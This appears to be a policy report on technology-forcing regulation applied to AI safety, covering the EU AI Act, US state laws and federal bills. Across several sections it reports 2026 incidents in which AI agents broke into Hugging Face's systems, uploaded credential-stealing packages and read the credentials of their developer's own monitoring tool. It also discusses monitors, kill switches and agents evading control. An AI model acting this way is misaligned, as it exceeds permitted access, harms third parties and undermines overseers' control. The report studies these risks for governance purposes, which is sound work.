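In a 1981 case about cotton dust in textile mills, the Supreme Court interpreted "feasible" in the same law as "capable of being done" and held that OSHA did not have to show that a standard's benefits exceeded its costs. According to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), by Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, the cotton dust standard cut crippling lung disease from 20% of the workforce to about 1%.

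### Carbon capture at power plants

Technology forcing has worked much less well for equipment that captures a power plant's carbon dioxide for underground storage. Section 111 of the Clean Air Act, the section at issue in *West Virginia v. EPA*, requires EPA to base its limits on technology that is "adequately demonstrated" and reasonable in cost, according to Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024). This standard allows some forcing, since a technology can be demonstrated without being common, but it gives opponents a good argument against anything new.

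In 2015 EPA required new coal plants to capture part of their carbon dioxide. No new coal plant with carbon capture has been built since, but E&E News' *EPA's power plant repeal could leave some rules in place* notes that companies weren't planning new coal plants without it either. A rule that applies only to new plants cannot create a market for capture equipment if nobody builds new plants.

In 2024 EPA went further and required 90% capture, from 2032, at coal plants that would run long term and at new gas plants meant to run most of the time. On 14 September 2026 the agency, under a new administration, repealed these requirements, finding that 90% capture was not adequately demonstrated, cost too much and could not be in place by 2032 (National Law Review, *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards*, 2026). CATF and NRDC (2025), two environmental groups, had argued that EPA was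 right in 2024 and that the agency was introducing a new and unlawful test of what counts as demonstrated.

The repeal took effect on 16 November 2026. Environmental groups had challenged it in the D.C. Circuit within hours of its publication, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026). The 2015 requirement remains in place for now, but EPA has proposed repealing it too.

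EPA (2026) estimates that the repeal would save up to $310 billion, but the agency was defending its own decision, and the figure includes tax credits that the government would no longer pay. The practical obstacle was still real, because captured carbon dioxide needs pipelines and storage sites that a power company may not be able to build alone. Carmakers had a similar problem with leaded petrol, which EPA solved with a separate rule for fuel suppliers. The larger difference is that Congress set the 90% cut for cars, whereas EPA itself chose the 90% for carbon capture, so a later EPA could reject it.

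### Four conditions, applied to AI

Technology forcing worked for cars and vinyl chloride when inspectors could measure the target, someone other than the regulated companies could supply the means to meet it or show that they existed, and the cost was limited. The regulator also had to be able to judge whether a company's excuse was valid. EPA was weakest on this condition in 1972, and the court made it reconsider.

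The table rates four things a legislature might demand of frontier developers against these conditions. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence about AI safety measures in earlier sections.

| Demand | Measurable | Outside suppliers | Bounded cost | Excuses can be judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop any agent automatically within a minute of a severe alert | Yes, from logs and drills | Yes | Yes, mainly work lost to false alarms | Yes |
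| Catch 99.9% of dangerous actions | Only for planted ones | Yes, if developers give them access | Probably | Partly, by comparing developers |
| Protect model weights against a determined government | Poorly, since a failed break-in proves little | Partly | No | Partly, with help from intelligence agencies |
| Guarantee that a model will never try to evade control | No | Unknown | No | No |

Automatic stopping is the best candidate for a rule that demands technology before it exists. The fully automatic shutdown that OpenAI wants and Anthropic's blocking monitors both fit the court's description of a technology that someone has conceived and can refine. A deadline of a year or two would be reasonable, because both companies built new monitors quickly after the 2026 incidents.

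A high catch rate is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than one dangerous action in 1,000, a tester would have to plant about 3,000 of them and see the monitor catch every one, because a monitor that missed one in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all. To show a catch rate above 90% with the same confidence, 29 would be enough. The 3,000 actions would also have to differ from one another and resemble what agents actually do, and a developer that knew the test set could tune its monitor to pass. Volkswagen similarly fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted.

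A better monitor also does little good without enough staff to act on its alerts, as in the first section's example. The target should therefore be the share of dangerous actions stopped in a realistic drill with the company's normal staff on duty.

Outside suppliers, who profit when a standard rises, can also give a regulator independent evidence. Makers of catalytic converters gave EPA test results from 116 vehicles, so the agency did not have to rely entirely on the carmakers. A security company could similarly sell software that checks an AI agent's actions, but it would need the developer's cooperation to read the model's reasoning, and only the developer can change the model's training. Demanding new technology is therefore more promising for safety measures that run outside the model than for the model's own behaviour. EPA's Administrator complained in 1972 that carmakers slowed progress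 by keeping their suppliers at arm's length. An AI rule could prevent this by requiring developers to let qualified suppliers test products on their systems.

Judging a company's excuse for not complying takes expertise that regulators often lack. The Office of Technology Assessment found that one of OSHA's main weaknesses was gauging what the most advanced technology could do. AI changes faster than smelting, so the problem would be worse for AI regulators. But a few experts with good access can learn a lot quickly, as the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack did in six days.

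### Hidden progress and pleas of infeasibility

A frontier developer has the same reason as Hooker Chemical to understate what it can do, and it would be harder to catch because outsiders cannot see an unannounced monitor the way they can sample the air in a factory. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy unrelated to avoiding regulation, so a regulator could not treat silence as evidence of bad faith.

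The 1972 waiver process provides a partial answer. EPA could subpoena companies that hadn't applied for a waiver, which made it harder for the applicants to present a united front, and the Academy gave an independent opinion. An AI law could give a regulator the same powers and require developers to submit internal test results with any request for more time. If one of eight developers had secretly met the target, the others' requests would fail once the regulator saw that developer's records.

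Stopping companies from colluding can also stop them from sharing useful research. The settlement of the 1969 lawsuit barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, and Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this left EPA without information it then had to gather through its own hearings. A better arrangement for AI safety would let developers share methods but bar them from agreeing on what to tell the regulator or when to adopt a method.

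The outcome of a case may depend more on who bears the burden of proof than on the evidence. In the car case, the law put the burden on the applicants, but once they had shown that their test cars failed, the judges required EPA to prove that its optimism was justified, partly because wrongly refusing a suspension seemed more harmful than wrongly granting one. For AI agents that could cause mass casualties, the same reasoning might lead a court to put the burden on the developer. A legislature should assign the burden in the statute, since a developer will have more information than the regulator about why its system fails.

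### Permission to release as a penalty

Withholding permission to release a model usually puts more pressure on a developer than a fine does. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a $10 million fine would cost the developer one day's sales, while a three-month wait for permission would cost about $900 million. Requiring permission also works before harm occurs, which is essential for models that anyone can download, because a fine can't recall the copies.

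The penalty for carmakers was also a ban on sales, but the judges did not believe that the government would enforce it against the whole industry. A ban on one AI model is more credible because the developer could keep selling its older models and customers could switch to a rival's. The court was inclined to agree with EPA on a similar point about cars, that the law allowed fewer models and less choice of engine as long as buyers could still get cars.

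The threat would weaken if every developer missed the deadline, or if the government wanted the model. It would also weaken if only one company complied, because the others would push for the rule to be relaxed late, which would hurt the company that had complied. The court feared this would happen to Ford. A regulator could reduce this risk by deciding on waivers well before the deadline and limiting them to individual models, so that the company that had complied could release its model first.

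Withholding release permission would not have prevented the 2026 incidents, however, because they happened during tests. A rule could instead withhold permission to run hacking tests with the filters off. A developer that could not stop its agents automatically would lose that permission, which would slow its research but not affect its customers.

### When nobody knows whether a solution exists

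In all the successful cases, engineers already knew roughly how to solve the problem. One test car had met the 1975 standard, and one lead refinery had come close to OSHA's final limit. No comparable example exists for a guarantee that an AI model will never try to evade control, and setting a deadline would not show researchers which approach will work.

Forcing can still be justified, because companies may not look hard for a solution that nobody requires, and a target can draw in researchers and suppliers who would otherwise work on something else. Standards that fall just short of the target can also be valuable, as the interim car standards were. During the 1972 hearings, EPA official George Allen argued that the agency could relax the standard later if insisting on it proved wrong, but could not easily reverse an unnecessary suspension. The judges rejected this argument for cars because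 1974 models were already much cleaner. It is stronger for AI, where no earlier rule has removed most of the risk.

The strongest argument against forcing is that, if no solution arrives, the rule must become either a ban or a permanent waiver. Politicians will be tempted to choose the waiver, and the public may then wrongly believe that a standard protects them. A short deadline can also push companies towards the wrong kind of solution. The judges in the car case noted that the industry had concentrated on converters and neglected cleaner engines, and that even an extra year might be too short to develop a cleaner engine. AI developers facing a similar deadline would probably add more filters and monitors to a model before trying to train one that needed fewer.

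A strict rule can increase the harm it is meant to reduce. If the 1975 cars had been expensive and unpleasant to drive, people might have kept their older, dirtier ones for longer. Similarly, users frustrated by a heavily restricted AI model could move to a downloadable one with no monitoring.

Rules can therefore reasonably force the development of automatic stopping and, with careful testing, of better monitors. Demanding a guarantee about a model's behaviour could amount to a ban, so a legislature should decide openly whether it wants one, perhaps together with limits on how fast capabilities may grow. It could also copy the lead standard, with intermediate steps and a fallback that protects people if the technology never comes, as respirators did for smelter workers. For AI agents that no one can reliably stop, the fallback could be to keep them out of hospitals, power grids and other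 places where a single mistake could kill.

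## What do the AI laws now in force require?

No AI law in force requires developers to invent safety technology, and few set a minimum standard even for existing technology. Most name a subject, such as human oversight or the security of model weights, and let the company decide how much is enough. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the strongest requirements for staff with training and authority, but they do not apply until December 2027. They cover uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring, not the hacking tests in which the 2026 incidents happened.

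### High-risk uses in Europe

The AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

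Article 8 of the EU AI Act sets the general duty on technology. According to the European Commission's *Article 8* page, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements in light of their purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". The required level therefore rises as the field improves, without a change to the law. But "generally acknowledged" probably means what most experts already accept, so if two of eight suppliers had a much better alarm, the other six could argue that the field had not yet acknowledged it.

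Article 14 covers human oversight and mostly requires the provider to build a system that people can supervise. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch it for anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also argues that regulators will find the awareness duty hard to enforce. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. People in Yan's experiment often approved excessive actions even when asked about each one, and such a warning would be unlikely to change that much.

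Article 14 is far more exact about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities. The rule is narrow, but it covers both technology and practice, and it shows that EU lawmakers were willing to set a minimum number of people when they could specify the decision that needed checking.

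According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support those people. They must also monitor the system as the provider instructs and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Stopping is also now OpenAI's default response to severe alerts.

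Article 26 does not specify how many overseers a deployer needs, and it expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. If a bank's AI made 10,000 credit decisions in an eight-hour day and the bank assigned one well-trained person to oversee them, that person would have less than three seconds for each. A regulator could object that the overseer lacks the necessary support, but would have to rely on the article's general wording.

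*Article 17* requires providers to run a quality management system, including risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting, record-keeping and resource management. This is a management-based rule, so the provider decides what resources are enough. A European standard could supply more detail. Lumenova AI, a vendor in the field, reports that Europe's standards bodies approved one, EN 18286, in July 2026, but that the EU has not yet cited it in its Official Journal. Until the EU does, a provider that follows the standard gets no legal presumption that it has complied.

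#### A softer training duty and later dates

Article 4, on "AI literacy", is the only general training duty in the Act that already applies. It originally required providers and deployers to make their best efforts to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments signed on 8 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support" their literacy. Under the new text, companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers explained that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones most. That is a fair reason to spare a bakery that uses a chatbot, but the change also relaxes the duty for companies that build the most capable models. By comparison, an American incinerator worker has to finish an approved course before controlling the plant's emissions.

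The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the date they took effect, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. Articles 8, 14, 17 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

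The delay also increases the number of exempt systems, because a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### A ban with a test of adequacy

The same amendments created a much stricter rule. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

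The preamble, which guides courts but does not itself bind anyone, explains what "adequate" means. The safeguards must both align with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of producing it. A provider using the best filter in the industry would therefore still be breaking the law if that filter stopped 90% of attempts and a regulator considered 90% too low.

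The safeguards mentioned in the preamble include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints. Somebody has to handle the complaints, so the rule covers operating practice as well as software, although it sets no staffing or training requirements. The rule also applies to models that anyone can download. The preamble takes into account how a provider releases its system, and the ban does not cover results that users can get only by making significant technical changes.

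This is the closest any AI law in force comes to a general standard for both safety technology and safe practice. A similar standard for AI agents would be harder to write because nobody can count the dangerous actions a monitor has missed, whereas inspectors can ask an image generator for forbidden pictures and count how many they get.

### The most capable models in Europe

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a group that includes the leading developers' main models. Its duties have applied since August 2025. Providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The Commission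 gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, it may evaluate the models, demand information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions.

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

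The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which it places beyond best practice. This is more demanding than the "generally acknowledged" state of the art in Article 8. Only two of the eight frontier developers in the earlier example rehearsed emergency shutdowns, so the industry might not yet generally acknowledge the practice. It could still count as state of the art under the code. Because the definition includes governance, it can also cover how a company organises its people. However, the code applies the phrase mainly to a signatory's written safety framework and its model tests. The safety measures themselves must be appropriate, and robust enough to withstand people who try to defeat them.

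A signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a government. That minimum is roughly RAND's level 3. The code lists measures for reaching the goal, such as making staff aware of insider threats, but a signatory may substitute others that achieve the same ends, similar to the equivalence clause in American air pollution law. Models less capable than one that anyone can already download are exempt.

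Under the code, senior management must ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk have appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information. The code sets no minimum for any of these, so a developer with two reviewers for 1,000 daily alerts would not automatically breach it. The developer would have to explain why two was appropriate, which is more than any American law requires.

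#### Doubts about internal models

The EU AI Act generally covers a model once its provider has placed it on the EU market, but it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that this matters for the attack on Hugging Face because the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July 2026, after the incident had started but before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

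OpenAI reported the attack to the Commission's AI Office but did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Some of the uploaded packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI may not have reported this incident partly because the Act's definition of a serious incident, which lawmakers wrote for AI products in use, seems to count only physical damage to property. The Commission interprets the term to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but its guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

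LawAI wants a broad interpretation, and notes an argument that a provider has to comply from the start of development if it plans to sell the model in the EU. If courts accept that argument, Article 55 would cover many of the tests in which incidents happen. It still wouldn't cover a model that a company never intended to sell.

### American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has become the model for other states. It requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The framework must cover many subjects, including the security of unreleased weights, the response to serious incidents, internal governance and the risks of internal use. According to the official summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".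 A developer could comply by describing an approach that makes very little use of them.

If the example company with two reviewers promises in its framework to run a monitor and review alerts "as resources allow", it complies while stopping 38% of dangerous actions. If it promises to read every alert and reads 40% of them, it breaks the law. The attorney general can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less.

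The Act's firmest duties concern reporting, but these are narrow too. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", and LawAI finds that three of the four categories require physical harm to have already happened. A foreign government could steal a model's weights without triggering the duty if nobody was hurt. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their own risk assessments of internal use, usually every quarter. LawAI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by doing less thorough assessments.

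Two California laws of September 2026 cover outside checks on AI. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News. Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether a verifier employs people with enough technical expertise. California therefore has a rule about verifiers' competence but not yet one about that of developers' own staff. SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

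New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits under the Illinois law begin in 2028, according to a summary of an article by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on internal channels for reporting risks and whistleblower protection. The Illinois audits check compliance, so they should reveal a developer that breaks its promises, but a developer with weak promises could pass every year.

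CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these laws with bills that failed, and finds that the strictest proposals failed while laws that resemble existing industry practice passed. For example, legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator to California's SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators also dropped such a duty from their act, so developers in both states need only disclose whether they use outside evaluators. Illinois kept the duty. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. That requirement was one of the few proposals that would have prescribed a safety technology, and none of the state laws that followed include it.

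### The federal position

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety. After Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its ability to find software flaws, the White House considered requiring a government review of the most capable models before release. The executive order it issued in June instead created a voluntary framework that lets companies give the government early access to their models. According to CSIS, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements to evaluate unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

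The government has nevertheless used its power over exports to restrict models. On 12 June it issued a directive barring non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme and wants Congress to replace it with clear rules on when the government may stop a release. A company that faces such an order has a strong incentive to satisfy officials, but it cannot look up how safe its model must be.

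On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that people fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of it.

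The accord covers technology, staffing and operating methods, which is more than most of the state laws specify, but it does not cover training. It has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies agreed in early December that each would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. There is no set deadline for the auditors to finish.

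An auditor who starts work on 31 December could have no standard to audit against for a month, after which each company will write its own. The statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* includes one goal, that models should not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could test that goal against the 2026 incidents.

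### Does any law require adequate safety?

ARI claims that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to "adequately address the risks inherent in frontier AI development". This is correct for the United States. SB 53 makes a developer describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safety measures before it releases a model. The law can penalise a developer that skips the review it promised, but not one that carries out the review and reaches a foolish conclusion. Ordinary liability law may hold a careless developer responsible for harm, but only after the harm has happened and somebody has sued.

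Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks and ensure adequate cybersecurity. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Outside the courts, the Commission therefore has the final say, not the developer. The new ban in Article 5 also requires adequate safeguards, and its preamble explains "adequate" more fully, but the ban covers only one kind of harm.

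ARI could reply that Article 55 is much weaker in practice. The article does not state how far a provider must reduce a risk. Signatories of the code write their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and commit to go ahead with a model only if it meets them. LawAI reports that the Commission has indicated it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A developer with lax criteria might therefore satisfy both the code and its main enforcer, at least until something went wrong.

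This reply is convincing on monitoring but much less so on security, where the code requires signatories to plan for insiders and criminals regardless of how much risk they are willing to accept. Anyone who could show that a hired attacker had stolen a signatory's model weights would have a good case that its protection was inadequate. As of December 2026, the Commission had held its powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how it will use them.

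Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make a case for the American approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules could entrench measures that do not work, while waiting could leave people exposed. On this view, SB 53 lets companies design their own practices but makes them disclose the evidence, so that later laws can be better. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, though both companies would also be subject to the stricter laws the report is meant to inform.

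The argument for letting developers set their own safety baseline was stronger when SB 53 passed in 2025 than it is now. The 2026 incidents supplied evidence about sealing test environments and staffing alerts, much of it from the companies' own disclosures and outside investigators rather than from SB 53. ARI adds that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years. Some of those changes may have been sensible corrections, but SB 53 gives the state no power to reject the others. In November 2026, California's governor published recommendations that the state set the baseline instead.

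### The laws against the four elements

In the table, "company decides" means the law requires a developer to address the subject but sets no level. A dash means the law has no requirement of that kind for developers or deployers.

| Law or arrangement | Applies from | Technology | Staffing | Training | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Generally acknowledged state of the art | Competent overseers with authority; two people for biometric matches | "Necessary" training for overseers | Monitor, suspend use if risky, keep logs six months |
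| EU AI Act, Article 4 | February 2025, softened July 2026 | — | — | Support AI literacy, no level | — |
| EU AI Act, ban on intimate and child-abuse material | December 2026 | Adequate and state-of-the-art safeguards | — | — | Correct reported misuse |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | August 2025 | Adequate cybersecurity, state-of-the-art tests | Appropriate resources (code only) | Awareness of insider threats (code only) | Mitigate systemic risks, report incidents |
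| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Company decides | Company decides | — | Follow own framework, report some incidents |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verifier criteria due by January 2028 | — | — | — | — |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Company decides | Company decides | — | Report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Audits from 2028 | Company decides | Company decides | — | Annual independent audit |
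| White House accord (voluntary) | Deadlines from 31 December 2026 | Monitoring of models, company decides the standard | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | — | Fix the problems that checks find |

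## Would the proposed AI laws allow such a standard?

No American proposal published by early December 2026 clearly gives a regulator the power to require safety technology together with the staff, training and procedures to run it. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest, because the government would set the safety standards and could require a certain level of human oversight. Under most other proposals, officials could approve models, shut them down or license private inspectors, and they would have to base any staffing rule on one of those powers.

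### Standards that the government would set

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills with the same basic design. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Under it, the government would write safety standards that models must meet, and government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before anyone used them, even internally. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the draft text on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy is the only Republican formally supporting any of the three.

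The draft would also let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The Center could read those words as permission for a staffing rule, such as requiring a trained person to read every serious alert or someone with authority to stop a run to be on call at all hours.

A developer would have a good argument that Congress meant the oversight power to cover AI that does research, not the reading of alerts during a hacking test, and a court could agree. The oversight power comes with a power to limit how fast AI capabilities grow, and Hashim and colleagues read the two powers together as allowing the government to ban fully automated AI research. The general power to set standards might not fill the gap, because those standards apply to models, and a model can pass every test even if nobody at the company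 is available to respond to an alert.

The word "human" could also prevent a developer from relying on fully automatic shutdown, unless the law accepted an equally safe alternative.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the developer would pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to employ enough people. But a company that thinks an attack is unlikely may still employ too few.

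### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing.

An approval power can support a combined standard if the regulator may attach conditions. The NRC does this when it approves a reactor's staffing plan and then holds the company to it. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a licensing regime for models, so a condition about the company's night shift could be challenged unless the Act expressly allowed it. Approval at release would also miss models that a company does not intend to release, such as the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

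The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, takes a similar approach. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, and these could include operating measures such as a team that investigates suspicious use.

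If the NSA missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead. The bill therefore has the same weakness as a monitor with too few reviewers, because models would pass through whenever the agency's staff had more work than they could handle.

### The FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would write their own safety frameworks. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 would also have the government set minimum requirements for those frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue the requirements and would review them at least once a year (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

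The bill defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", the same phrase used in California's SB 53. Minimum requirements for a framework could reasonably cover both who is on call and which monitor runs. Large developers would have to follow their frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The bill's wording is weaker than it first appears, because it mostly requires a framework to include "information relating to how" a developer does things such as securing model weights or responding to incidents. A developer could argue that the government may decide which subjects the framework covers but not how many people answer alerts. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office would support this argument, because it describes the rulemaking power as "narrow".

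The bill also has a drafting gap that one added sentence would close. The summary states that frameworks must meet the government's minimum requirements, but Section 4, which contains both the duty to follow a framework and the penalty for breaking that duty, does not mention those requirements.

#### Verifiers and a test of benefits

The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation. This would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would assess the company's governance, monitoring and response to risks, including risks from models used only inside the company. It would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The Under Secretary's regulations would determine when a correction is mandatory.

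A verifier could therefore tell a company to hire more reviewers. But each verifier would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, so two developers with different verifiers might face different staffing standards.

The verifier would also have to apply an unusual test, because the bill treats safety measures as "acceptable" if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose that, without monitoring, the agents at the example company in the first section would have a one in ten chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, an expected loss of $5 billion. Suppose also that the risk falls in proportion to the share of dangerous actions stopped, and that the model's expected benefits are $10 billion.

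| Reviewers | Dangerous actions stopped | Expected loss that remains | Benefits outweigh risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 38% | $3.1 billion | Yes |
| Five | 95% | $0.25 billion | Yes |

Three more reviewers at $500,000 each would cost $1.5 million and reduce the expected loss by $2.85 billion. But the company passes with two, so a verifier applying the definition literally could not require five. The test can also be stricter than best practice, because a model whose risks exceed its benefits fails even if its developer is the most careful in the industry. A better definition would also require developers to take any further measure that costs little compared with the risk it removes.

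#### The November revision

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues say the revision is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. If that is right, verifiers would be the main federal route to better staffing.

The revision would leave states more room to regulate. The July bill would have barred them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Under the revision, federal law would displace only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A state could then write its own combined standard without the FRONTIER Act overriding it.

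### Requiring an off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would directly require one safety measure, that companies keep the ability to stop or shut down their AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules. Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day.

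The ability to stop a system is useful only if someone uses it in time. OpenAI could have stopped its tests on 19 July 2026 several hours before it did. The department could reasonably write rules that count a company as able to stop its agents only if the shutdown is automatic or a person with authority is always available. Congress could remove any doubt by adding the word "promptly" and a duty to hold drills.

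The bill's coverage is a bigger problem. As Broadband Breakfast points out, it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others, so it would not have covered the attack that prompted the bill. It also covers a system only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model would therefore be exempt during its first months in use, when its developer knows least about how it behaves, unless the department treated it as an update to an older system.

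California's governor made broader recommendations in November, including the state-set baseline that SB 53 lacks. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes several others. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency, independent evaluators would oversee every major AI company, and companies would have to build kill switches that their own AI systems cannot compromise.

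That last requirement would require new technology. In July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool, so a switch that relied on ordinary passwords would probably not be good enough. Testers could check a switch by having agents attack it in a sealed environment, although a pass would show only that those particular agents failed to defeat it.

The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act deals most directly with monitoring. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body that sets technical standards, would write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and watching what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The guidelines could describe good staffing in detail, but companies could ignore them unless another law made them binding.

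### What the developers propose

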